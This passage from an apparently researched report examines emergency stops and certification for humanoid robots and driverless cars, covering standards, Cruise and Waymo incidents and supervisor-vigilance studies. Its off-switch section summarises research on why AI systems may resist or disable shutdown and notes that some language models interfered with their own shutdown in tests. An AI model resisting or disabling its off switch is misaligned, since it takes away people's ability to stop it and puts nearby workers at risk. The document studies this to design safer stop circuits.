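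Sun and colleagues used these simulated stops to train a monitor that predicts at each moment whether the robot could stop safely. In five new runs on the real robot, it recognised 94.1% of the unsafe moments but raised false alarms in 30% of the safe ones. When the researchers changed the friction in the simulation to include much grippier surfaces, the share of unsafe moments the monitor recognised fell from 88.8% to 74.7%.

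With a stricter threshold, the monitor detected more than 99% of the unsafe moments in simulation but also flagged 38% of the safe ones. Sun and colleagues wrongly argue that this satisfies safety integrity level 2, roughly equivalent to performance level d. A safety integrity level for this kind of machine depends on how often the whole system fails dangerously per hour and how carefully engineers developed it, whereas the 99% is the share of unsafe moments that a program labelled correctly in a simulation of one task. Three of the paper's authors also wrote the Siemens study, in which they accept that a monitor like this doesn't by itself provide a certifiable failure rate.

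The monitor could still prevent accidents by stopping the robot before it reaches a position where it can no longer stop safely, or by warning engineers that the shelf is too close to where the robot swings its arms. This would reduce the risk, but nobody has yet measured the reduction well enough to state it on a certificate.

### A standard for robots that need power to stand

Existing standards don't tell an assessor how to judge whether stopping a robot makes it safe. According to IEEE (2025), an association of engineers, most of them assume that a robot is either fixed or stable when it stands still. A proposal from BSI, the British standards body, identifies the gaps. ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks but excludes those that have to balance. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots but not the risks created when they move around, and ISO 13482 does not cover industrial workplaces.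 Researchers have also paid the problem relatively little attention. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most were about physical safety and fewer about standards.

ISO 25785-1 is supposed to fill the gap. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade association A3, told ZDNet Korea that the industry had trouble agreeing on what a humanoid is. The draft therefore covers any industrial mobile robot that, in ISO's words, "could become unstable in the absence of power", including four-legged robots and wheeled ones that balance. Work officially began in May 2025, and more than 120 experts from 17 countries now take part. Publication is planned for mid-2028, which Franklin called fast for a standard.

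The standard will apply only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access, so it won't cover a humanoid in a shop or a home. Part 1 covers the robot itself. A separate Part 2 will cover fitting it into a particular workplace, including the shelves, the aisle and the passing worker.

The drafters' hardest decision may be what to accept as a safe state. If standing still is enough, manufacturers will need evidence that their balancing software works for as long as the robot stands there. If the robot has to sit down first, the software will only need to be shown to work for the few seconds it takes to sit. A controlled collapse would require less software, but the robot would need more empty floor space.

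### When a car stops in the wrong place

A driverless car stays upright when it loses power, but a stationary car can still be in the way, and moving it is sometimes more dangerous than leaving it there. Engineers use the term "minimum risk condition" for the state a car should reach, if possible, after a fault. A typical example is standing at the side of the road.

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car. The driverless car, which belonged to the General Motors-controlled company Cruise, braked hard, hit her and stopped with her underneath. It then pulled over, dragging her about 6 metres at up to roughly 11 kilometres an hour. She survived with serious injuries.

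If the car had stayed where it was, it would not have dragged her. Cruise told the federal road safety regulator that the car had tried to get out of traffic because its software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. Pulling over is sensible after most minor crashes, but here it was dangerous because she was under the car, which the software had not detected. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how the software behaved after a collision.

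On 24 October 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits, finding that the cars were not safe for public use and that the company had misrepresented safety information. According to the DMV, Cruise had at first shown officials video only up to the car's first stop, which left out the car dragging a pedestrian afterwards. Cruise said it had played the whole recording. Lawyers whom Cruise hired to investigate concluded that employees had tried to play it, that a poor internet connection had probably interfered, and that nobody had mentioned the dragging aloud. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to the state's utilities commission and $1.5 million to the federal regulator over its reporting of the crash, and another $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge of filing a false report. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis that December.

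More often, driverless cars cause trouble by stopping and staying stopped. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and put out the traffic lights. Jacobs reports in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark* that Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, had more than 800 cars in the area. The cars' software treats a junction with dead traffic lights as one where everyone stops and takes turns. But according to GSMinfo, a Ukrainian technology site summarising an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, many cars stood still and sent requests for remote help, and there were too few remote staff to handle them all.

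Waymo's cars in San Francisco stopped for two minutes or longer nearly 1,600 times in one day, and people had to remove about 60 of them by hand. One held up an ambulance for 40 minutes. Mass Transit's *CA: Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (2026) reports that the mayor texted Waymo's co-chief executive at 5:46 p.m. that a car was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times. The city needed a quick way to make the cars move, and a kill switch would not have helped because they had already stopped. The EU's Machinery Regulation addresses a similar need in autonomous mobile machinery by requiring that a remote supervisor be able to move a machine to a safe position as well as stop it.

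Similar stalls happened throughout 2026. After the fireworks on 4 July, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic near the Golden Gate Bridge, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. Barmann (2026) reports in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* that the mayor took the matter up with the state. On 18 November, heavy rain flooded parts of the city. Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet in advance, but one car blocked a flooded junction and another broke down, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*.

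A potentially more serious incident happened in San Diego the same month, when a Waymo car with two passengers stopped on a railway crossing just as the gates came down around it. Mondo's *Robotaksi završio na šinama, pa ubacio u rikverc i probio rampu* reports that the passengers got out, and that the empty car then reversed through a gate, breaking it and the car's rear window. Nobody was hurt. Breaking through the gate was probably right, and a stop button that worked perfectly would have kept the car on the tracks.

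In response, California's DMV banned Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November 2026 (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). In one of the incidents behind the ban, three of its taxis had driven into a closed construction zone. The ban will last until Waymo shows that its cars can safely handle construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). The newspaper adds that Waymo's cars cause few serious injuries and that their crash rate per mile is falling. A car that stops whenever it is unsure may avoid many collisions, but it can harm the people in an ambulance behind it by delaying them.

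### What would settle the question

For humanoids, the most useful evidence would come from stopping them at random. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, recommends withdrawing a robot's permission to act at random points during its work and comparing how it responds with a preapproved plan. Such tests would stop a robot in mid-step, or with its arms inside a shelf, about as often as a real emergency would. They should use a full-size robot carrying a full load, on the kind of floor where it will work.

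To be 95% confident that fewer than one stop in 100 ends in a fall, a manufacturer needs about 300 test stops in a row without a fall. For fewer than one in 1,000, it needs about 3,000. Most of these tests could be done with nobody nearby and a harness to catch the robot, as long as the harness stayed slack until the robot was already falling.

Establishing a failure rate for the balancing software would take longer, because the software can fail at any time, not only during a stop. Showing from experience alone that it meets performance level d would take about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure. A thousand humanoids each working 3,000 hours a year could reach that in a year. But a software update might change how the robot falls, so the manufacturer would then have to restart the count or show that the update made no difference.

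For driverless cars, regulators would need to see what a car does after it has stopped with a person underneath it, a fire engine behind it or a train approaching, and how soon somebody can move it if its software doesn't. A count of successful stops would not show this, and the cars in San Francisco stopped very reliably.

Until manufacturers can show results like these, a warehouse can keep people away from the robot instead. If they stay further away than its stopping distance plus the length of its fall, the supervisor can press the button without worrying that the robot will land on someone.

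## Will a person use the switch in time, and will the robot accept it?

Many warehouses don't have enough room to keep people that far from a robot. In these buildings, the supervisor has to notice a problem, decide to stop the robot and press the button, and then the robot has to obey. Most measurements of how well people notice problems and intervene come from cars, because carmakers already sell automation that drivers are supposed to supervise.

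### How quickly people take over

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on cars that drive themselves but ask the driver to take over when they reach their limits. It measures takeover time from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate input, usually turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than a tenth of the way. It cites an earlier analysis of 520 cases, which found a mean of 2.72 seconds, with averages for individual cases ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Reports from four manufacturers, covering 1,143 takeovers in real cars, give a mean of 1.14 seconds. The manufacturers' drivers were probably trained testers, which may explain the difference.

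Some drivers take much longer than average to take over. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) cites a study in which drivers under no pressure took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. Busy surroundings also slow people down. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues cite, young drivers with nothing else to do needed 2.58 seconds on a quiet road and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. Asking drivers to take over earlier helps only up to a point, because they may mistake a very early request for a false alarm.

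Safety engineers assume that people walk at 1.6 metres per second. At that speed, someone would cover more than 4 metres in 2.72 seconds, and the robot would not yet have begun to stop. A supervisor whose thumb is already on the button might react in half a second, but only if she is watching. The takeover times above are all measured from an alert, and the robot in the warehouse never gave one.

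Drivers do often step in without waiting for the car. Wang and Zhou collected recordings of 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads, and examined 6,206 in which the driver was keeping to a lane or following another vehicle. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began before the system switched off. But the danger often grew briefly afterwards. In 2,031 cases the car was still closing on the one in front when the system switched off, and in 78.5% of these the two came closer to colliding in the next five seconds than they had in the previous five. When the driver braked, the danger peaked an average of about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off.

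These recordings show that people can notice trouble for themselves, but not how often they miss it, because the recordings include only drivers who intervened.

### How attention fades

People get worse at watching for rare events the longer they watch. *Underload on the Road* (McWilliams and Ward, 2021) traces this finding to research on radar operators in the 1940s. Most of the decline happens in the first 15 minutes, then performance levels off. The paper lists 20 studies of drivers supervising partly automated cars. They had between 10 and 184 participants, and all but two used simulators. Drivers commonly reacted more slowly to emergencies the longer they had been supervising.

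*Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton, 2018) tested whether drivers of a simulated automated car would keep noticing hazards that the automation might miss. By the end of the drive, they spotted 30% fewer hazards than at the start, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018). In a follow-up study, drivers' ability to react to such hazards fell by as much as 21% after 40 minutes, according to Auto Dealer Today's *Study* (2019).

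The decline may be worse in a warehouse, because attention fades more when there is less to respond to. A simulator study has to include several hazards within an hour to measure anything. On real roads, one automated car that McWilliams and Ward mention needed its driver only once every 150 to 250 miles, or roughly every two to four hours at motorway speed. A humanoid robot good enough to work among people might go for weeks without a dangerous movement. But people may try harder when somebody could really get hurt. If the 15-minute pattern holds, giving the supervisor a break every two hours would help little, because most of the decline would happen before each break.

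### Trusting the robot, or feeling sorry for it

An attentive supervisor may still not press the button if she assumes the robot is working correctly. In 2016 Paul Robinette and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology reported an experiment in which a robot guided 26 people to a room, one at a time. It guided half of them badly. A few minutes later, the researchers released artificial smoke and set off an alarm, and the robot offered to guide each person out. All 26 followed it, including those it had guided badly before. In smaller follow-up trials, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still didn't leave the way they had come in.

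This test measured whether people would follow a robot, not whether they would stop one, and the participants may have assumed that a university would not put them in danger. Still, it suggests that one odd movement may not make a supervisor suspicious.

People also hesitate to switch off a robot that seems intelligent and agreeable, or one that objects. In a 2007 experiment by Christoph Bartneck and colleagues, people played a game with a robot and then had to switch it off. They hesitated about three times as long when the robot had been clever and agreeable as when it had been neither. In a 2018 experiment, Aike Horstmann and colleagues let 85 people choose whether to switch off a small humanoid robot. For about half of them, the robot objected and asked to stay on. Of the 43 people who heard the objection, 13 left the robot on, and the other 30 took about twice as long to switch it off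 as people whose robot had not objected.

Nobody was in danger in either experiment, and Horstmann's participants had no particular reason to switch the robot off. People would presumably hesitate less if the robot were about to hit someone. But even a one-second delay could cause an injury, and manufacturers can easily avoid this delay by not programming robots to plead. China's proposed control for turning off a humanoid's emotional mode would help only if someone had used it before an emergency, because nobody should have to press two buttons during one.

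### A person with only the button to think about

*Somatic Safety* (Benford, Caleb-Solly and colleagues, 2025) describes what may be close to the best supervision a robot could have. Over more than a year, professional dancers, some of them with disabilities, improvised with two robot arms. One dancer moved the first arm by hand and the second arm copied it, while another dancer responded to the second arm. Each arm had its own operator, who had to watch it and the dancers closely and press the emergency stop if there was trouble.

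In one dance, the robot's arm swung down and touched a dancer's back. The operator had her hand over the stop button and was visibly worried, but didn't press it. She said afterwards that she had considered stopping the robot but decided to trust the dancer, who seemed to be taking the risk on purpose. The dancer called it one of the nicest moments she had had with the robot.

On another occasion, somebody played the wrong recording, and a robot arm began an unexpected movement next to a dancer who was leaning back on cushions with her prostheses off. The operator already had her hand over the button. After 12 seconds she began following the arm with her eyes as it sank. After 20 seconds the dancer drew in her arms and glanced at the operator, and the person running the software stood up. After 27 seconds the robot arm turned quickly towards the dancer's legs. The operator pressed the button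 two seconds later, when the robot arm was close to the dancer's thigh, and it stopped without hurting her.

Three people in the room had been growing uneasy for about ten seconds before the operator pressed the switch, but nobody had said anything. She apologised as she pressed it. She was afraid she hadn't pressed it properly, and she worried about spoiling things for a dancer who was enjoying herself.

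Benford and colleagues chose these incidents to illustrate an idea, so we can learn little from them about how often operators succeed. But they do show that the operator's main difficulty was telling a risk the dancer had chosen from one she hadn't, rather than reacting quickly enough. That required knowing both the robot and the dancer. A warehouse supervisor faces a similar problem whenever a worker steps close to a humanoid, since the worker may have a good reason. The supervisor also knows that a needless stop will hold up the work. Practising with the button would help, as Benford and colleagues suggest, and so would a promise from her manager that nobody will criticise her for a false alarm.

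### One supervisor and many robots

Few companies will pay for one supervisor per robot. Suppose a supervisor looks after 20 humanoids, and each needs her attention for one minute an hour. She is busy for 20 minutes of every hour, so about one alert in three will reach her while she is dealing with another robot. If the robots give no alert, she has to be looking at the right robot when it becomes dangerous.

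That calculation assumes that the robots have problems at unrelated times. During San Francisco's power cut, many of Waymo's cars needed help at once. A warehouse's humanoid robots might too if a software update or a lighting failure disrupted them all.

But a supervisor can also have too few robots. According to McWilliams and Ward, people perform best with a moderate amount to do, and badly with too little or too much. A supervisor might therefore stay more alert with three robots than with one. She still couldn't watch all three at once, so the company would have to find the best number by testing.

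### The off-switch game

Pressing the switch in time achieves nothing if the robot's software blocks it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell explains why software might do this: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A robot that has stopped usually scores badly on its goal, so a robot that chooses whichever action scores best may resist being stopped, even if it has no fear of death.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, a paper of which Russell is a co-author, worked out when such a robot would do better to leave its switch alone. In their game, the robot is considering an action, such as carrying a box through a busy aisle. It can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the human allows it or stops the robot. Its goal is to do what the human values, but it is unsure how much she values this action.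 Its incentive to wait is

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

U is the action's value to the human, π(U) is the probability that she allows an action of that value, and E is the average over the possibilities, weighted by the probability the robot's software assigns to each. The first term is the value of waiting. The second is the value of acting at once or of switching off, whichever is higher. The robot gains by waiting if Δ is greater than zero.

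Suppose the trip through the aisle has a 0.9 probability of being worth +10 and a 0.1 probability of being worth −20 because it hurts someone. Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. A perfect human would allow every good trip and stop every bad one, and a stopped trip is worth 0, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. The gain from waiting, Δ, is therefore 2. If the human chooses wrongly at rate e for both good and bad trips, waiting is worth 9 − 11e, so the robot gains by waiting only if e is below 2/11, or about 18%.

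In this example, needless stops lower the value of waiting much more than missed ones do. If the human stops a share f of the good trips and misses a share m of the bad ones, waiting is worth 9 − 9f − 2m. A supervisor who is asleep stops nothing, so waiting is worth 7, the same as acting at once. If a nervous supervisor catches every bad trip but also stops a quarter of the good ones, waiting is worth only 6.75, and the robot would do better to bypass her. Frequent false alarms could therefore give the robot a reason to disable the switch. The fading attention found in the driving studies would not, though it does put the warehouse worker at risk.

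A higher estimated chance of success also weakens the robot's incentive to wait for the human. If its software estimates a 99% chance of a good trip instead of 90%, acting at once is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, where e is the human's error rate. Waiting is then better only if the human is wrong less than about 2% of the time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot never loses by letting a perfectly rational human decide whether to switch it off, and that it gains if its planned action could turn out either good or bad. They accept that a robot is sometimes right to ignore a human. For example, a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch. They also warn designers against making a robot as uncertain as possible about whether its actions are good, because it would then be of little use.

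### Where the argument can fail

The proof assumes that the human knows what the action is worth to her and that asking her has no downside. Neither assumption held in the warehouse accident. The supervisor didn't know that the turn was dangerous, and the robot would have had to pause mid-turn to wait for her answer.

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) objects that the human's signal may mislead the machine. The machine may mishear her answer, or she may lie or deceive herself. In his example, an assistant program is 90% sure that its user wants an expensive hotel, and it does better to book without asking if more than about 1.2% of her answers are misleading. A machine with good evidence should arguably sometimes overrule a mistaken human, but Neth answers that this is reassuring only if the machine's starting beliefs are sensible, and that these are presumably as hard to specify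 as the right goals. The off-switch game was attractive because it seemed that designers would not have to get such details right.

A machine may have reason to bypass even a perfectly rational human if the two have different information. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) imagine an assistant program that has code for deleting files. Only the human can see whether her computer runs an old or a new operating system, and only the assistant can see which system the code is for. Code for the new system would crash an old computer, while code for the old system does little harm on a new one. If the assistant always asks permission, the average payoff is 1. If it asks only about code for the new system and runs code for the old system without permission, the average rises to 1.75. The best policy for both of them therefore includes sometimes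 bypassing her. Garber and colleagues also show that giving the human more information can make the machine defer less.

In a warehouse, the supervisor might see a worker approaching from behind a shelf while the robot's sensors detect that a box is slipping. Showing her more of the robot's data might help her make better decisions, but it wouldn't necessarily make the robot defer to her more often.

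Programming errors are a more ordinary threat. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot with a one in ten chance of containing an error that gives it the wrong goal. The faulty robot may ignore an order to shut down, and it does so much harm that the human loses on average whatever orders she gives. This is a problem for the off-switch game, because people need a stop button most when the designers have made a mistake.

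A robot that learns by trial and error might also learn to block its button because doing so earns it more reward. In *Enter the Matrix*, Riedl and Harrison (2017) simulated a robot that earned 10 points for every moment at its workplace and lost a point for every moment elsewhere. It earned 9,967 points in a trial when left alone, but 5,655 when a simulated person sometimes pressed the button and moved the robot away. If the robot was still learning and happened to disable the button, it could regain many of the lost points and learn to disable the button again. Their solution is to feed the robot's software a simulation while the real robot stands still, so that it never registers a loss of points. This works on a small grid, but a crowded warehouse would be hard to simulate convincingly enough.

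*The shutdown problem* (2024) suggests that the difficulty is more general. Its theorems indicate that machines meeting some seemingly innocuous conditions will often try to prevent people from pressing their shutdown button, or cause them to press it, even when doing so puts the machines at some disadvantage.

All this applies to machines that weigh their options and choose the best. Neth acknowledges that nothing in current designs, such as the transformer used in most language models, obviously works this way. Yet in tests, some language models, including one steering a robot dog, have interfered with their own shutdown, and researchers disagree about why.

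### A stop that doesn't ask

An emergency stop on a conventional robot arm avoids most of these problems because its contactors cut the power whatever the software calculates. Carey compares his faulty robot with one that must always obey the order to shut down, and finds that the human can expect to gain 0.9 points with the obedient robot instead of losing. He calls the proofs about uncertain robots "no substitute for a working shutdown button". One small stop circuit is also much easier to check than everything a robot has learned.

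Carey notes that a robot might avoid situations in which the button works. A humanoid could in principle do this by staying where the radio signal is poor. The watchdog timer that Ding and colleagues used would prevent it, because their robot stops when it loses contact.

The harder problem is that a humanoid relies on software to stop without falling. If the software that chooses the robot's tasks could alter the stopping software, it could disable the switch meant to overrule it. Manufacturers can avoid this by running the stopping and balancing software on a separate computer that ignores commands from the rest of the robot once someone presses the button.

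### Testing the supervisor and the switch

Ben Green proposes that organisations should prove human oversight works before they rely on it. A company could test this by staging faults. At random times during ordinary shifts, without warning the supervisor, it would make a robot behind a barrier move in a way that looked dangerous. It would record how often she missed the fault, how long she took to respond and how often she stopped a robot that was working normally. It would repeat the test with different numbers of robots and at different points in the shift. To be 95% confident that supervisors miss fewer than one fault in 20, it would need about 60 staged faults in a row without a miss.

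If the staged faults are too frequent, they will keep the supervisor more alert than usual. A company could use this effect to keep supervisors alert by never ending the tests. Airports do something similar when they insert images of fake weapons into the X-rays that security staff examine.

An inspector should first check whether any software that chooses the robot's actions can reach the stop circuit. If it can, the manufacturer should test the robot in situations where stopping would spoil its task and it has some way to block the button, and repeat the tests after every update that affects how it chooses actions. A robot that passes might still interfere with its switch in an untested situation, so a stop circuit that the software can't reach is better evidence than any number of successful tests.

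The results would also clarify who should answer for an accident. If supervisors stopped only a third of the staged faults in time and the manager opened the aisle anyway, he could hardly blame a supervisor for not stopping a real one in time.

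## What does an outside certificate show, and who answers for it?

A company has to decide whether to buy a robot before it can stage faults in its own building, so it relies on other people's tests and often sees only a certificate. After the warehouse accident, the manager who opened the aisle could say that an outside body had approved the robot. The strength of that answer depends on the tests behind the certificate, and the injured worker may want to know whether the body that ran them owes her anything.

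### How a machine gets its certificate

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), sets broad safety requirements. European standards organisations work out the technical detail in committees that work by consensus and usually include manufacturers' engineers. Following the standards is voluntary, but a machine that follows one the EU has officially listed is legally presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers.

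The manufacturer then assesses its own machine. According to the preamble, conformity assessment should remain "solely the obligation of the manufacturer", even when an outside body takes part, because nobody knows the design better. According to *Regulation 2023/1230/EU*, an overview by the EU's workplace safety agency (EU-OSHA), the manufacturer writes the technical documentation, draws up the declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark.

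Most machines go on sale without an outside check. Annex I of the Regulation lists the riskier ones in two parts. Machines in Part A must always be assessed by a notified body. Manufacturers of Part B machines can do without one if they fully apply standards that cover all the relevant requirements, according to draft minutes of the Machinery Expert Group (2026), which advises the European Commission.

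A notified body can examine the design and a specimen of the machine, approve the manufacturer's quality system, or check every machine individually. Individual checks would be slow and expensive for a humanoid that sells in the thousands, so the assessor would probably never see the particular robot that hit the worker.

The manufacturer chooses the notified body and pays its fee. To protect the independence of notified bodies, the European Union bars them from designing, selling, using or advising on the machines they assess, and requires their staff to be free from financial pressure. National authorities decide which organisations may act as notified bodies, and monitor them afterwards.

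Certificates also expire. TÜV SÜD, a German certifier, issued one for a range of emergency stop switches after a test that the manufacturer requested voluntarily. The certificate is valid until a listed date unless cancelled earlier. Under the directive that the Machinery Regulation replaces, manufacturers had to ask a notified body to review a type-examination certificate every five years.

A certificate for a part doesn't cover the whole machine. The American certifier UL evaluated samples of an emergency stop button as a "recognized component", a category for parts that are incomplete or have restricted uses. Such parts are meant to go into complete equipment that is submitted to UL separately. A humanoid robot could therefore have a certified stop button even though nobody can yet certify its stopping function, which depends on software that keeps it balanced.

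### A certified robot arm

The difference between certifying a safety function and certifying behaviour is easiest to see in a robot that stays in one place. Mantis Robotics' press release *MR-1 Robot Arm Now Certified to ISO 10218 and ISO 13849* (2026) announces that the testing company SGS's Finnish subsidiary has certified an arm that works near people without a fence. The arm can lift 5 kilograms, reach 90 centimetres and move at up to 10 metres per second. At that speed it would cross its reach in less than a tenth of a second, so it has to slow down before anyone gets close. Its sensors monitor the surrounding area, and it adjusts its speed when something approaches.

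The company says that all 47 of the arm's safety functions meet performance level d, which allows fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours. Across 1,000 arms that each run 6,000 hours a year, a function that only just met this level could fail dangerously up to six times a year. Most of those failures would hurt nobody, because the arm can only injure someone within reach. A buyer can use the figure to help decide, for example, how often people should work beside the arm.

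A buyer can't tell from the performance level whether the arm will pick up the right object or move in a way people expect. The performance level also doesn't cover everything the arm might be holding. ISO 10218-1 deals with the robot itself, and a second part of the standard deals with installing it for a particular job. An arm that moves safely with a cardboard box may be dangerous with a knife, so the installer has to assess the knife.

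Certifying behaviour would mean showing that the robot chooses safe movements in the first place. Suppose an assessor puts a humanoid in 3,000 randomly chosen arrangements of shelves, boxes and people, and it never moves dangerously. The assessor can then be 95% confident that it would move dangerously in fewer than one in 1,000 such arrangements. But a busy robot might meet 1,000 arrangements a day, so a robot that passed this test could still move dangerously almost once a day. The result is also weak evidence about safety in a warehouse whose layout differs from those in the test.

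Engineers prefer to certify a simple safety function rather than the robot's more complicated behaviour. If a separate system reliably stops a robot arm whenever someone comes near, the assessor doesn't have to predict what the arm would have done next. This approach works less well for a humanoid, because stopping without falling is itself complicated behaviour.

### Six kinds of machine that need a notified body

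The summary in the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* and a briefing by the law firm Baker McKenzie between them give the six categories in Part A:

1. removable shafts and similar devices that transmit power from one machine to another, including their guards;
2. guards for those devices;
3. lifts for servicing vehicles;
4. portable fixing tools and other impact tools that fire a cartridge;
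5. safety components that rely on machine learning for a safety function and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour";
6. machines with such a system built in, if nobody has sold the system separately.

Humanoids are not on the list. In the sixth category, the notified body must examine only the learned safety system, and the manufacturer assesses the rest of the machine. A humanoid could therefore use learned software to choose every movement and need no outside assessor, as long as its safety functions are conventional.

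Whether a notified body must examine a robot's software can depend on what counts as a safety function. The European Union defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase risk. Slowing the robot when a camera detects a person clearly qualifies. Balancing arguably qualifies too, if the emergency stop relies on it to keep the robot from falling on someone. If the manufacturer trained the balancing software by machine learning, a notified body might then have to examine it. The manufacturer could object that balancing is just part of walking and therefore not a safety function.

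The manufacturer might find some support for that reply in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus. Under its preamble, software has a safety function for the purposes of the AI Act only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks, and software meant solely for automation or convenience does not. But the Machinery Regulation keeps its own definition.

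The Commission could end the argument by adding humanoids to Part A. It may do so if a type of machine presents a serious risk and no listed standard covers the relevant requirements, or if the methods for assessing a new technology are uncertain. Humanoids that work among people seem to qualify on both grounds.

### Does a frozen model evolve?

Most machine learning systems stop learning before they are sold. The manufacturer trains the software, fixes its parameters and installs the same version in every robot. Notified bodies will examine most learned safety functions if these fixed models count as having "self-evolving behaviour", and hardly any if they don't.

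Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues that the law covers frozen models because learned behaviour is hard to predict whether or not the learning continues. Intertek sells assessments of this kind, so it would gain from the wider reading, but the Regulation's preamble supports that reading to some extent. It lists "data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity" as the reasons for including these systems. A frozen camera system that learned to recognise people from photographs depends on its data just as much as one that is still learning. It may miss a worker crouching behind a box if few of the photographs showed people crouching.

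The preamble also contains the best argument against Intertek. It excludes software "incapable of learning or evolving, and programmed only to execute certain automated functions". A frozen model can't learn, so it meets the first half of that description. Intertek could reply that it doesn't meet the second half, since nobody programmed its responses in the ordinary sense. However, the Regulation, as quoted by the Austrian-German safety software company IBF Solutions, also requires manufacturers to consider hazards that might arise during a machine's life from the "intended evolution" of its behaviour. That requirement makes most sense for machines that keep changing after sale. The wording as a whole seems to favour the narrower reading, although the reasons behind it favour the wider one.

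Manufacturers will probably have to decide without an official answer whether their robots need an outside assessment. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the Commission's guide still had no agreed chapter on AI safety functions in October 2026, three months before the Regulation applies. The Commission's guide won't be binding, so a court may have to settle the question. Until then, manufacturers can either pay for an assessment they may not need or declare their own robots safe and risk finding out later that they broke the law.

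If outside assessment is required only for robots that keep learning, manufacturers have a reason to freeze their software. A robot with frozen software won't learn to gallop after delivery, as Matthias's robot dog does, but its behavior in an unfamiliar aisle may still surprise the people who trained it.

The Commission has to add detailed requirements for the AI itself to the Machinery Regulation so that they apply by 2 August 2028, according to IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. Until then, notified bodies will have to judge learned safety functions mainly against more general rules.

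### What an update does to a certificate

Even a frozen model changes when the manufacturer updates it. If the manufacturer sends every humanoid new software in March, a certificate from January no longer exactly describes the robots in use.

The European Union requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan and that creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. A change meets this definition only if it also requires new guards or protective devices that involve altering the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties for the part of the machine it affects.

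Suppose the warehouse company retrains its humanoids to carry taller boxes, and they become so unsteady that they need extra measures to keep them upright. The company has probably made a substantial modification and would have to assess the robots again. If the manufacturer planned the same update before it sold the robots, the update isn't a substantial modification. The manufacturer should have covered it in the original risk assessment, which has to include foreseen software updates.

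This gives manufacturers a reason to describe future updates broadly. A risk assessment that mentions "improvements to load handling" might appear to cover almost anything. If a machine has a type-examination certificate, the manufacturer must also tell the notified body about changes that may affect conformity and get them approved. But the manufacturer decides whether an update might have such an effect, and it may not know that new carrying software has changed how the robot falls.

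A certificate would be more useful if it named the exact software version and the tests that have to be repeated for a new version. The warehouse manager, or an investigator after an accident, could then compare the version on the certificate with the one in the robot.

### Safety cases for driverless cars

Developers of driverless cars face the problem of certifying a car's behaviour, because no fence separates it from pedestrians. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, calls for a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular place.

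Part of a safety case might claim that a robotaxi will not stop on a railway crossing. The developer would argue that the car can locate the crossings and enters one only when there is room on the other side. As evidence, it might offer map checks, simulations and road tests. An assessor would look for situations the argument doesn't cover, such as a queue that stops after the car has entered the crossing. UL 4600 also calls for the developer to keep measuring performance after launch, and to revise the argument if events contradict it.

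Ordinary certification checks a machine against fixed requirements, so it works badly when nobody has written them yet. A safety case can cover new behaviour because the developer has to propose and defend its own claims. It also helps hold the developer answerable, since it records what the developer believed and why. If a self-driving car stops on a crossing, investigators can find the claim that turned out to be false.

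The weakness is that the developer largely decides what it is assessed on. UL 4600 doesn't set a minimum level of road safety or a fixed set of road tests. It requires independent assessment, but the assessor may work for the developer as long as they are independent of the people who made the safety case. If a developer never thought of railway crossings, its safety case might be long and careful but not mention them, and the assessor would have to notice the omission.

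Some companies also commission outside audits. In 2025 Waymo announced that TÜV SÜD had audited its remote assistance programme. Such an audit can show that remote staff have suitable training and procedures, but not necessarily what will happen when hundreds of cars request help at once, as they did during San Francisco's power cut that December. After its 2023 crash in San Francisco, Cruise paid the engineering firm Exponent to investigate the technical causes, and published the findings. In both cases the company chose the auditor and agreed what it would examine, so the public doesn't know what an auditor free to set its own scope would have examined.

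### Auditors who depend on the firms they audit

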